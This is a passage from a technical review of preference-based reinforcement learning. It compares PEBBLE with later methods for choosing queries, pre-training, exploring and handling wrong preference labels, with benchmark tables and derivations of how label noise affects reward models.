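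In the same experiments, the uncertainty schemes drew more "equal" answers from a teacher who was allowed to give them, yet led to higher returns. Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain pairs carry more information. A tie can be informative if the networks disagree, because it moves a network that predicted 0.9 towards 0.5. But it provides no gradient for a network that already predicts 0.5, since that network's loss is at its minimum. The gain from entropy sampling therefore probably comes from close pairs on which the teacher has a preference.

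The timing of the questions also mattered little. Lee and colleagues kept the total number of questions fixed and tried two schedules, one with twice as many questions in the first session and fewer later, and one with half as many at first and more later. In most environments, neither did much better than equal sessions. The first session can only show clips from exploration, so doubling the share of questions about those clips evidently made little difference.

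### Questions about behaviour the agent has left behind

Hu and colleagues offer an explanation for why elaborate query selection often achieves little. Uncertainty-based schemes are designed to improve the reward model everywhere, but the agent needs accurate rewards mainly for its current behavior. The reward model can be highly uncertain about a pair of clips showing movements the agent has abandoned, yet labeling that pair may do nothing to improve the current policy. They call this problem query-policy misalignment.

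Their first evidence comes from a small navigation task in which an agent must cross a plane to reach a goal, with a budget of eight questions. Uniform and disagreement sampling typically chose segments outside the region that the current policy visited. They also measured the likelihood of the queried segments under the current policy on Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run, and found it low for PEBBLE. A policy gives probabilities only for actions, so a low likelihood shows that the agent would now act differently in those states, but doesn't show that it has stopped reaching them.

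They also give a bound on the error of the Q-network. Let ε be the average error of the learned reward over the states and actions that the current policy visits, and α the average error in fitting the Q-network to that reward. Then the average error relative to the true Q-values is at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α

With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 contributes up to 1 to the value error. The bound does not include errors where the policy never visits. This is a good argument for accuracy near the current policy, but the bound only concerns how well SAC can evaluate that policy. To improve the policy, SAC must also judge actions the policy doesn't yet take, and overestimating their reward can lead the agent to choose worse actions.

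Query-policy alignment (QPA) picks segments for labelling at random from the ten most recent trajectories in most tasks, and from the most recent 30 or 60 in the robot-arm tasks. Until the feedback budget runs out, SAC also takes half of each batch from these trajectories and half from the whole buffer. QPA still relabels the whole buffer, although the reward model now gets no new labels on older behaviour. The extra weight on recent data presumably helps to limit the harm from errors in those older rewards. QPA also cuts 20 pairs of shorter snippets out of each labelled pair and trains the reward model on those too.

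Hu and colleagues ran each method five times with an error-free scripted teacher. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the returns, or of the success rates for the three robot-arm tasks at the bottom. PEBBLE used disagreement sampling.

| Task (labels) | PEBBLE | QPA | SAC with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk (100) | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Cheetah-run (100) | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
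| Quadruped-run (1,000) | 410 ± 114 | 496 ± 139 | 660 ± 129 |
| Humanoid-stand (10,000) | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 | 503 ± 86 |
| Door Unlock (2,000) | 74% ± 38 | 80% ± 38 | 100% ± 0 |
| Drawer Open (3,000) | 58% ± 41 | 65% ± 43 | 92% ± 17 |
| Door Open (3,000) | 80% ± 40 | 84% ± 15 | 100% ± 0 |

The gain on Walker-walk is large, but the gains on the robot-arm tasks, five to seven percentage points, are small compared with the variation between runs. QPA differs from PEBBLE in several ways, but changing only the choice of segments considerably improved performance on Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run. When Hu and colleagues went back to drawing 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole buffer, performance on the locomotion tasks fell.

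These results are weaker evidence against exploration data than they may seem. All nine exploration episodes fit into QPA's window of ten, so the teacher sees the same kind of clip in the first session under either method. By the second session, 20,000 steps later, exploration episodes make up about 9 of the 29 available to PEBBLE, and by the sixth they have dropped out of its 100-episode window. Most of the outdated clips that QPA avoids therefore come from earlier policies that were already training on a learned reward.

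### More recent work on choosing clips

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) retested QPA on six robot-arm tasks with five runs each. After a million steps, QPA averaged 53% success, the same as PEBBLE. It did much better than PEBBLE on Handle Press (80% against 42%) and much worse on Window Close (26% against 60%). On Door Unlock, where Hu and colleagues had found a small advantage for QPA, it reached 28% and PEBBLE 52%. On this evidence, using recent clips does not reliably improve performance on robot-arm tasks.

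Ni and colleagues object that an uncertain clip may show a robot that hardly moves, which people find hard to judge. Their scheme samples random pairs from the replay buffer, keeps those in which the robot's hand moves the most, and then selects pairs in which the hand moves in different directions. The full method averaged 86% when added to PEBBLE and 97% when added to a stronger baseline, Meta-Reward-Net. But it also gives the agent a bonus for visiting rarely seen states that resemble those in the labelled clips, so these averages do not isolate the effect of the choice of questions. Easier judgement cannot explain the gain either, because the scripted teacher in these simulations answers correctly however similar two clips look.

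Other recent methods use simpler selection. *UBP2* (2026) samples segments uniformly and relies on better exploration to make the questions informative. Adikari and colleagues also sample uniformly. Entropy sampling gave a consistent but small advantage on their Cheetah task, and segment length mattered more. With 300 queries per teacher, agents trained on single steps learned faster at first but levelled off after about 200,000 steps, and agents trained on 50-step segments overtook them.

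Their set-up is also close to the opposite of QPA, because all questions throughout training are about behaviour from the exploration phase. On the Cheetah task, their agents still reached more than 90% of the return of agents trained on the teachers' true rewards. They did not test questions about recent clips, so QPA's choice might have done even better. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that questions about old exploration are mostly wasted. The amount of data may explain the difference. By default, they use 3,900 queries per teacher and 100,000 steps of exploration on this task, whereas Hu and colleagues used 100 queries and 9,000 steps in their Cheetah runs. A pool that large may already contain most of the movements that the agent later needs, and with so many labels a few irrelevant questions do little harm.

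## How much does pre-training help when the preference labels are correct?

The first evidence for PEBBLE comes from experiments with a scripted teacher that always prefers the segment with the higher true reward. Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their re-implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer on-policy algorithm. They also trained agents directly on the true reward, using SAC and PPO, to show how well each algorithm does when it doesn't have to infer the reward. They ran every experiment ten times.

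On the locomotion tasks Cheetah-run, Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, PEBBLE received 400, 700 or 1,400 labels and Preference PPO received 1,400 or 2,100. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE performed as well as SAC with the true reward. Preference PPO did not match PPO even with 2,100 labels. A person would need just under two hours to provide 1,400 labels at the rate of 750 an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume.

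PEBBLE also matched SAC and beat Preference PPO on six robot-arm tasks from Meta-world, where the positions of the arm and the goal changed from episode to episode. These tasks took many more labels, though for shorter segments of 10 steps. Lee and colleagues used budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 labels for Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open and Button Press, and 25,000 and 50,000 for Sweep Into and Drawer Open. A person would need about 67 hours to give 50,000 labels, so the result at that budget only applies to a scripted teacher.

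PEBBLE differs from Preference PPO in three ways: it explores first, it learns off-policy, and it picks questions by entropy instead of disagreement. The gap between the two methods therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of pre-training.

### Separating exploration from the rest

The ablation on Quadruped-walk comes closer. Lee and colleagues started from a version that already relabelled its replay buffer, and adding the exploration phase made it learn faster and finish at a higher return. They attribute this to the teacher seeing more varied behaviour, which leads to a better-shaped reward. That is plausible, but the exploration phase also passes on a trained policy and a filled buffer, and either could help too. One way to separate these effects would be to show the teacher clips from exploration and then train a fresh policy, but Lee and colleagues did not run this control.

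They did add pre-training to Preference PPO, and it improved performance on Quadruped and Walker. PPO doesn't reuse old transitions, so here the gain presumably came from the pre-trained policy, the clips or both. They report no such gain on Cheetah. (That would fit Cheng and colleagues' choice of a much shorter exploration phase for this task.)

B-Pref, the benchmark from the same year, cannot show how much pre-training helps, because its main comparison gave every method the exploration phase and the same way of choosing questions, including the SAC and PPO agents that trained on the true reward. PEBBLE beat Preference PPO in most environments, by a wide margin on the robot-arm tasks. Since both methods had explored, this lead must have another source, most likely off-policy learning with relabelling. Much of PEBBLE's original lead on the robot arms probably came from this too.

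Some correct labels are also more useful than others. On Quadruped, agents did better with a teacher who skipped pairs of poor clips, or who called nearly equal clips a tie, than with one who always picked the clip with the higher true reward. A teacher who must always choose will prefer one clip even when the robot is lying on the ground in both and has moved only slightly more in one. Exploration should make such pairs rarer, but B-Pref does not report how often they occurred.

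### Behaviours taught by people

Lee and colleagues also acted as teachers themselves, judging one-second clips for at most an hour per behaviour. They taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 queries, a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200, and a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 queries for a backflip. The two backflip experiments differ in their learning algorithms and in who gave the labels, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to exploration.

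In another test, the two-legged walker trained on the benchmark's own reward learned to hop on one leg and still got the maximum score. With 200 human labels, it learned to walk on both legs. This is a good argument for learning rewards from people, but it isn't evidence for pre-training, because Lee and colleagues did not repeat the human experiments without the exploration phase. They also knew how the method worked and what behaviour would help it, unlike an ordinary user.

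### Getting more out of each label

PEBBLE still does poorly when labels are very scarce. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) keeps the exploration phase but changes how the reward model trains, first by adding pseudo-labelling. The program draws unlabelled pairs of segments from past experience, ten times as many as the teacher has labelled, and the reward model predicts the teacher's answer for each pair. A prediction becomes a training label if its probability is above 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. The reward sums of the two segments must therefore differ by more than log(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.6 or log(0.999 / 0.001) = 6.9.

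A label that the model already predicts with 99% probability has a loss of only 0.01, so training on it changes little. The second addition, temporal cropping, makes such labels more useful. It cuts a shorter clip from each of the two segments, with the same length but different starting points, and keeps the original label. The model will often be less sure about the shorter clips, and training then moves its prediction towards the label. The technique assumes that cropping doesn't reverse the preference. If the teacher preferred a segment for a jump in its last few steps, a crop that leaves out the jump may have the wrong label even though the teacher made no mistake.

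With an error-free teacher and five runs per task, SURF beat PEBBLE on all six of Park and colleagues' robot-arm tasks and matched SAC with the true reward on four. On Window Open, SURF matched SAC with 400 labels, while PEBBLE was far behind. PEBBLE may need fewer than the 2,500 labels that Park and colleagues say it needs to catch up, about six times SURF's number, because they took that figure from the original PEBBLE experiments, where it was the smallest budget for this task. On Walker-walk with 100 labels, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped, and combining them worked best. SURF's advantage was largest at 50 and 100 labels, consistent with SURF mainly making up for missing labels.

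Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead continue to explore after the teacher has started answering. Their method, RUNE, gives the agent a bonus where the reward models in the ensemble disagree:

r_total = mean of the predicted rewards + βₜ × their standard deviation

The weight βₜ starts at 0.05 and shrinks by a fixed proportion ρ at every step. With ρ = 0.0001, for example, it halves about every 6,900 steps. Because the tanh keeps each predicted reward between −1 and 1, the bonus is never much more than 0.05. The bonus sends the agent towards states and actions whose reward is still uncertain given the labels, whereas state entropy rewards any unfamiliar state, whether or not the teacher would care about it.

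Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on PEBBLE with an error-free teacher and five runs per setting. The table gives final success rates and standard deviations at the smaller of the two budgets they tried for each task.

| Task (labels) | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open (5,000) | 94% ± 8 | 99% ± 2 |
| Sweep Into (5,000) | 80% ± 8 | 90% ± 14 |
| Door Unlock (2,500) | 64% ± 45 | 80% ± 40 |
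| Door Open (2,000) | 90% ± 20 | 100% ± 0 |
| Door Close (500) | 80% ± 40 | 100% ± 0 |
| Window Close (500) | 86% ± 28 | 99% ± 2 |

The average rises from 82% to 95%. On every task, RUNE with the smaller budget did at least as well as PEBBLE with twice as many labels. But the improvement on Door Close may be due to a single run, because the 80% ± 40 result there is what four successful runs and one complete failure would give.

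In RUNE's comparison runs, all agents were pre-trained by exploring for 9,000 steps. PEBBLE learned faster when Liang and colleagues kept a state-entropy bonus on throughout training, and also when they used either of two bonuses based on predicting the next state. The short exploration phase evidently leaves some useful exploration undone, at least on these robot-arm tasks. RUNE learned faster than PEBBLE with any of these three bonuses. The comparison with plain PEBBLE somewhat favors the bonuses, because Liang and colleagues tuned them and reported the best settings, but kept PEBBLE's original settings.

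PEBBLE trains the reward model only to reproduce the teacher's answers. Meta-Reward-Net (MRN), which Liu, Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, also trains it on whether its rewards produce a good Q-network. At the inner level, the Q-network and the policy train on the current learned rewards. The outer level uses the Q-network to predict the teacher's answers, and adjusts the reward model so that the next Q-network would predict them better. Ni and colleagues' agents reached 97% success when built on MRN and 86% when built on PEBBLE, which gives an idea of how much this adds when labels are correct.

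SURF, RUNE and MRN all build on PEBBLE and keep its exploration phase, so their gains are in addition to any from pre-training.

### Where exploration falls short

Maximizing state entropy encourages the agent to explore every coordinate of the state. This does little harm in the usual benchmarks, because nearly all the coordinates describe the robot or the objects around it. In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2025) added coordinates of random noise, drawn afresh from a standard normal distribution. The scripted teacher's labels did not depend on these coordinates and were all correct. When 90% of the features are irrelevant, a Cheetah state grows from 17 numbers to 171.

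Their method, R2N, trains the networks to ignore the noise. It starts by removing 80% of the connections from the inputs to the first layer of the reward model. After every 100 updates, it drops the weakest fifth of the remaining connections and adds the same number where the gradient is largest, which is where a new connection would reduce the error fastest. It prunes the policy and the Q-network in a similar way. The table shows final returns on Cheetah-run with 1,000 labels, averaged over five runs.

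| Share of irrelevant features | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with R2N |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 765 | 710 |
| 20% | 737 | 757 |
| 50% | 678 | 737 |
| 70% | 474 | 598 |
| 90% | 238 | 385 |
| 95% | 109 | 280 |

With 90% irrelevant features, increasing the number of labels from 100 to 10,000 raised PEBBLE's score only from 176 to 277. The gains from SURF and RUNE also disappeared under these conditions. Over 14 runs on Cheetah, PEBBLE scored 238, SURF 260 and RUNE 202. Adding R2N raised each score to between 405 and 411.

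The formula for the intrinsic reward suggests that exploration suffers badly here. Two independent draws of a noise coordinate differ by a squared distance of 2 on average, so 154 of them contribute about 308. Suppose one state is 3 units from its neighbour in the real coordinates and another is only 0.5 units from its neighbour. Without noise, the first state's reward is higher by log 3 − log 0.5 = 1.79. With noise, the distances become √(308 + 9) = 17.80 and √(308 + 0.25) = 17.56, and the difference in reward shrinks to 0.014. This is smaller than the variation from the noise alone, which typically changes the logarithm by about 0.06 from one pair of states to the next. Dividing by the running standard deviation enlarges both effects equally, so the agent's reward is still close to random.

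Muslimani and colleagues did not test this directly, but the exploration phase is certainly not the only part that suffers. At 90% noise, agents scored 327 when only the policy and Q-network were pruned and 265 when only the reward model was, not far above PEBBLE's 238. R2N also leaves the nearest-neighbour distance unchanged, since no network computes it. That may be one reason R2N recovers less than a third of what PEBBLE loses at 90% noise. Measuring the distance only over the coordinates that the pruned reward model still uses might help, but would require some labels before exploration.

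Results on two tasks with large states show no sign that exploration stops working beyond a certain number of coordinates. Quadruped has 68 coordinates by Muslimani and colleagues' count, and exploration helped on this task in the PEBBLE ablation. On Humanoid-stand, which uses a simulated human body with 67 coordinates, PEBBLE reached about three-quarters of the return of SAC with the true reward in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Large states could still cause trouble, even when every coordinate matters, because exploration can cover so little of them. If each coordinate is divided into just "high" and "low", Cheetah's 17 coordinates allow 131,072 combinations and Humanoid's 67 allow more than 10²⁰, but 10,000 steps of exploration can visit at most 10,000. However, most of these combinations are physically impossible or of no interest, and their number is a poor guide to results.

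Pre-training probably also helps less on tasks that require precise contact. An arm can reach many new states by moving through empty space, but a drawer's coordinates change only if the hand catches the handle. Lee and colleagues did not record how often exploration moved the object. The scripted teacher may also hide the problem because the benchmark rewards are dense, meaning they give credit for partial progress. This teacher can give a useful label by preferring the clip in which the hand gets closer to the handle, while a person who only cares whether the drawer opened would call the pair a tie. A later method called TREND replaces exploration with a few demonstrations, which show the contact directly.

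### Pre-training on data without rewards

PEBBLE pre-trains only briefly. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) relies much more on pre-training. Its method, FB-PbRL, is offline, meaning the agent learns from a fixed dataset of past behaviour and never acts in the environment during training. FB-PbRL also needs no reward model.

The method is based on the successor measure, a discounted count of how often the agent will visit each state if it takes an action now and then follows a given policy. Suppose an action leads to 4 discounted visits to state X and 6 to state Y. If the reward is 1 in X and 0.5 in Y, the value of the action is 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 7. The visit counts don't depend on the rewards, so the agent can learn them before it knows the task.

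FB-PbRL stores these counts in two networks. The forward network F describes where an action leads, and the backward network B describes the states it may lead to. A list of numbers z stands for the task, and the Q-value of an action is

Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z

During pre-training, the program tries many random values of z and trains a policy that takes z as an input. Once the labels arrive, it looks for the z that agrees with them. It averages the outputs of B over each segment, which gives one summary z⁺ for the preferred segment and another, z⁻, for the rejected one, and then minimises

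loss = − log [exp sim(z, z⁺) / (exp sim(z, z⁺) + exp sim(z, z⁻))]

where sim is the cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with similarities in place of reward sums. In the full method, the program also fine-tunes the two networks and the policy while it searches.

Yang and colleagues used datasets collected by agents that had explored to earn a prediction-error reward. A scripted teacher provided 2,000 labels, and they did five runs per task. The table shows returns averaged over four tasks in each domain. PointMass is a simple environment in which a point must reach one of four corners.

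| Domain | Best competing offline method | FB-PbRL, search for z only | FB-PbRL with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| PointMass | 338 | 69 | 571 |

On Quadruped, cutting the budget from 2,000 labels to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%. Skipping the reward model also helped. A variant that fitted a reward model to the same kind of labels and fine-tuned on its rewards averaged 714 on Quadruped and 537 on Cheetah. On two datasets with human labels, FB-PbRL was clearly ahead on one version of a pen-turning task (89 against 75) and about level with the best competitor on a button-pressing task (71 against 70).

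These results are good evidence that reward-free data can help a method learn more from the same number of labels. They don't show that FB-PbRL is better than PEBBLE, because all the competing methods were offline too, and PEBBLE can use its learned reward to guide the collection of new data, while FB-PbRL is limited to its dataset. In PointMass, FB-PbRL scored 927 for the top-left corner but only 6 for the bottom-right. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's uneven coverage and to short segments that carry little information about rarely visited regions. Coverage cannot be the whole explanation, since an ordinary forward-backward agent with access to true rewards averaged 236 for the bottom-right corner, though with a standard deviation of 172.

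### The theoretical case for exploring before asking

Yang and colleagues also argue theoretically that the search for z leads to a nearly optimal policy if the labelled data cover enough of the environment and the estimation errors are small. They assume that the true reward is a linear function of what the backward network has learned.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) make a more direct case in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the total reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the distance covered and the energy used, with unknown weights. Their algorithm first learns how the environment behaves, without labels. It then collects pairs of trajectories whose features differ in ways that earlier pairs have not covered. It asks the teacher to compare the pairs only after collecting them, then estimates the weights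 and computes the best policy for those weights.

With high probability, the resulting policy's return is within a chosen error ε of the best possible. The number of labels needed grows polynomially with the number of reward features, d, and in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many labels. A more complicated environment requires more exploration but not more labels, as long as d stays the same. This is the clearest theoretical reason to explore first, since exploration takes the agent's time instead of the teacher's.

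Deep networks don't meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes a fixed list of features, but PEBBLE's reward model learns its own during training. It also requires an exact search for the best policy, while SAC may find only a mediocre one. Even when the assumptions hold, the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible gap between two reward sums. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that factor is about 5 for a gap of 1 and about 22,000 for a gap of 10. The sums over two of PEBBLE's 50-step segments can differ by up to 100, so the bound gives no usable estimate of how many labels PEBBLE needs.

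The exploration in the theorem is also more selective than PEBBLE's. It looks for trajectories that differ in the features the reward depends on, so it would ignore a coordinate of random noise, whereas PEBBLE seeks variety in all coordinates. Because the theorem's algorithm can collect suitable trajectories for every feature in advance, it needs only one round of queries to the teacher. PEBBLE has to keep querying the teacher because a deep reward model generalises poorly from early labels alone.

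## How do wrong preference labels damage reward learning?

In most of the experiments so far, a scripted teacher always picks the clip with the higher true reward. But people sometimes press the wrong key, lose concentration, or remember only the end of a clip. Lee and colleagues designed B-Pref to measure how much such faults harm learning, by simulating teachers that each have one fault.

### Six simulated teachers

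A B-Pref teacher knows the true reward of every step. For each pair of segments, A and B, the program goes through four steps.

1. **Skip.** If the true rewards sum to less than a threshold δ_skip in both segments, the teacher gives no label.
2. **Tie.** If the two sums differ by less than a threshold δ_equal, the teacher calls the segments equal.
3. **Choose.** Otherwise the teacher prefers A with probability exp(βG(A)) / (exp(βG(A)) + exp(βG(B))). G is a weighted sum of the true rewards in which each step counts γ times as much as the step after it. (This γ belongs to the teacher and is separate from the agent's discount factor.)
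4. **Slip.** With probability ε, the program reverses the choice.

The constant β measures how consistent the teacher is. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β approaches infinity the teacher always picks the segment with the larger G.

| Teacher | Settings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | Always picks the higher true sum |
| Stoc | As Oracle, but β = 1 | Errs more often the closer the two sums are |
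| Mistake | As Oracle, but ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten, whatever the pair |
| Skip | As Oracle, but δ_skip above 0 | Declines to compare two poor clips |
| Equal | As Oracle, but δ_equal above 0 | Calls close pairs a tie |
| Myopic | As Oracle, but γ = 0.9 | Judges mostly by the end of the clip |

For Skip and Equal, the threshold is a tenth of the current policy's average reward over a clip of the same length. If a walker earns a reward of 800 in a 1,000-step episode, its average for a 50-step clip is 40 and the threshold is 4. The teacher's threshold therefore rises as the agent improves. Myopic puts 65% of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step clip.

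The Mistake teacher gives every pair the same chance of a wrong label. The Stoc teacher's errors depend on the gap between the two clips' true reward sums. It picks the worse clip 27% of the time when the sums differ by 1, but only 0.7% of the time when they differ by 5. Its overall error rate therefore also depends on the scale of a task's rewards, and it may be much less reliable on one task than on another.

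Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time to isolate its effect, but real people probably have several of these faults at once. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five faults to every query, and the resulting reward models differ substantially from those trained by an error-free teacher.

### Results on the benchmark

B-Pref scores a locomotion agent by its normalised return:

average true return after learning from preferences / average return after training on the true reward

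In Hu and colleagues' Walker-walk runs with 100 labels, PEBBLE scored 389 and SAC with the true reward scored 949, so PEBBLE's normalised return was 0.41. For robot arms, B-Pref uses the success rate instead of normalised return. Lee and colleagues ran each setting ten times and averaged the middle half of the results so that a single failed run would not dominate the average.

PEBBLE and Preference PPO both did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, whose labels are never wrong. They often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, although Mistake reverses only 10% of its labels.

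Cheng and colleagues later tested PEBBLE with four of these teachers over five runs. As in B-Pref, Equal and Skip led to better results than Oracle on Quadruped, and they did at least as well on the other tasks. The table shows returns for the first two tasks and success rates for the other two.

| Task | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 ± 44 | 931 ± 18 | 904 ± 27 | 763 ± 166 |
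| Quadruped | 620 ± 194 | 743 ± 107 | 776 ± 66 | 623 ± 200 |
| Button Press | 100% ± 0 | 100% ± 0 | 100% ± 0 | 99.8% ± 0.4 |
| Hammer | 37% ± 45 | 53% ± 34 | 55% ± 34 | 48% ± 40 |

This is probably because Oracle must choose even when A's sum is only 0.01 higher, so the reward model learns to separate two clips that are practically equal.

The Myopic teacher, which gives more weight to the end of a clip, sometimes prefers the clip with the lower total true reward, but this clearly hurt results only on Walker. Its errors follow a fixed rule, and a robot that is walking well at the end of a clip was usually walking well earlier too.

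### Why a reversed label has so much influence

Let P be the reward model's predicted probability that the teacher prefers A, and let y be 1 if the label favours A and 0 if it favours B. P depends only on the difference between the reward sums, D = S(A) − S(B). The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to D is

−y(1 − P) + (1 − y)P = P − y

Training moves D in the opposite direction to this derivative. Suppose A is the better clip and the model predicts this with P = 0.95. A correct label gives a derivative of −0.05, so training raises D slightly. A reversed label gives a derivative of 0.95, which is 19 times as large, and training lowers D. Since each sum includes the reward of every step in its clip, the reversed label lowers the rewards throughout the better clip and raises them throughout the worse one.

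Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, describe the same imbalance in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains language models on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO also gives a label more weight when the model ranks the pair in the opposite order.

This weighting is useful when the labels are correct, because it concentrates training on the pairs that the model gets wrong. But the loss is the same whether the model or the teacher made the mistake. If one of ten labels on similar pairs is reversed, then at P = 0.95 the nine correct labels push P up with a total weight of 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, while the reversed label pushes it down with a weight of 0.95. Training therefore lowers P to 0.90, where both weights are 0.9.

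PEBBLE usually queries pairs for which P is near 0.5, where correct and reversed labels produce gradients of about the same size. But a reversed label stays in the dataset, and as the model becomes more confident about similar pairs, that label's gradient grows while those of the correct labels shrink.

Lee and colleagues tried to limit the damage with label smoothing, which replaces the targets 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. With the Mistake teacher and 500 queries on Walker, smoothing made only a marginal difference over five runs. This may be because, at P = 0.95, smoothing reduces the size of the derivative for a reversed label only from 0.95 to 0.90, but reduces it for a correct label from 0.05 to zero.

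### What uniform noise does with unlimited data

Suppose the teacher labels the same pair over and over, reversing the correct answer with probability ε, and the model can fit that pair without affecting any other. The average derivative is then

(1 − ε)(P − 1) + εP = P − (1 − ε)

This is zero at P = 1 − ε. The best-fitting difference between the reward sums is the log-odds of that probability:

D = ln((1 − ε) / ε)

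The table shows this difference, together with an estimate of how many more labels the noise makes necessary.

| Error rate | Best-fitting P | Difference D | Labels needed, relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | no limit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.85 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.41 | 25 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough |

At any error rate below 50%, the better clip still gets the higher sum of predicted rewards. The difference between the two sums shrinks, but if all such differences shrank by the same factor, the same behaviour would still earn the most reward. At 50%, the labels contain no information.

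The last column is 1/(1 − 2ε)², a factor that Chowdhury and colleagues derive for DPO. Intuitively, if each correct label counts as +1 and each reversed label as −1, the average label is worth 1 − 2ε. The number of labels needed to tell a small average from zero grows with the inverse square of that average. Their proof applies to simplified policies, well-covered data and a loss that corrects for a known error rate. PEBBLE makes no such correction, so the column is only a rough guide to how many labels it needs.

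*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes reward learning from 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noise-free answer. The scaling trend found with clean labels persisted with a slightly looser fit, and the paper suggests that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model for a language model scored 84% on a standard test when trained on clean labels, 76% when half its training labels were random, and 53%, close to chance, when all of them were. With only two possible answers, a random label is right half the time, so making half the labels random is roughly like reversing a quarter of them.

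The argument has limits even with unlimited data, because a reward model can't fit each pair separately. Take four clips, A to D, from best to worst, and an error rate of 30%. Suppose the teacher compares A with B, A with D, and C with D many times, but B with C only rarely. The frequent comparisons lead the model to score A 0.85 above both B and D, and C 0.85 above D. C then scores the same as A and 0.85 above B, although B is the better clip. The few comparisons of B with C have too little weight to correct this. With error-free labels, the differences wouldn't have to be a particular size, so the model could satisfy all four comparisons by ranking the clips correctly. PEBBLE also compares some kinds of clips more often than others, because it selects its questions by uncertainty.

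Noise can also distort the relative sizes of reward differences when the teacher was already inconsistent. At an error rate of 30%, a preference that the teacher would express 99% of the time without noise appears in 70% of labels, and one expressed 60% of the time appears in 54%. In log-odds, the first preference is 11 times as strong as the second without noise, but only about 5 times as strong with it. A reward model trained on these labels would undervalue large improvements relative to small ones.

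*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) notes that the Bradley-Terry model has no formal proof of robustness to noisy labels, and cites evidence that it degrades at error rates above 10%. The free-fitting argument shows that uniform noise need not destroy the ranking, so much of the harm in practice probably comes from having few labels and memorising the wrong ones. However, that argument does not prove that the Bradley-Terry model is robust.

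### Small datasets and memorised errors

PEBBLE draws new pairs at each session, so it has no repeated answers to average, and only correct labels on similar pairs can offset a wrong one. In a first session of 50 questions with a 10% error rate, about five labels will be wrong. If three of these concern the same movement, there may be no correct labels to offset them.

Each network in PEBBLE's reward model has on the order of 100,000 parameters, far more than the 500 or 1,000 labels in a typical Walker experiment. It can therefore fit an individual wrong label by raising the reward of whatever distinguishes the wrongly preferred clip. In Cheng and colleagues' Walker runs with 1,000 labels, the reward model trains for roughly 150 to 200 passes through the data, which gives it many chances to fit such labels. The gradient from a reversed label shrinks only once the model has learned to predict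 the wrong answer.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where reward models tend to memorise incorrect patterns and policy training then amplifies them. In PEBBLE, relabelling worsens the damage by copying each new reward-model error into all past experience. The Q-values then accumulate these errors over future steps.

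Overrated behaviour tends to appear in later clips, where the teacher can reject it, but underrated behaviour may disappear from new experience altogether. For example, if a wrong label makes an early upright step look bad, the agent may avoid standing up, and the teacher will have few chances to correct the mistake.

### PEBBLE at rising error rates

Cheng and colleagues trained PEBBLE with the Mistake teacher at three error rates while keeping the number of labels fixed. The table gives returns for the first two tasks and success rates for the other two, averaged over five runs.

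| Task (labels) | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (500) | 749 ± 123 | 490 ± 252 | 230 ± 172 |
| Quadruped (2,000) | 292 ± 166 | 171 ± 26 | 125 ± 38 |
| Button Press (10,000) | 93.1% ± 10.6 | 21.6% ± 15.3 | 17.8% ± 25.2 |
| Hammer (20,000) | 36.6% ± 41.4 | 20.0% ± 17.8 | 15.7% ± 12.0 |

The harm from a 10% error rate varies a lot between tasks. If the Oracle results above used the same budgets, as seems likely, PEBBLE lost more than half its return on Quadruped, about 15% on Walker, 7 percentage points on Button Press, and nothing on Hammer. Its performance on Button Press collapsed between error rates of 10% and 20%.

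Doubling the number of labels helped on Walker, but very little on Button Press.

| Task | Error rate | Original budget | Twice the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 20% | 490 | 656 |
| Walker | 30% | 230 | 431 |
| Quadruped | 20% | 171 | 212 |
| Quadruped | 30% | 125 | 165 |
| Button Press | 20% | 21.6% | 26.2% |
| Button Press | 30% | 17.8% | 22.0% |

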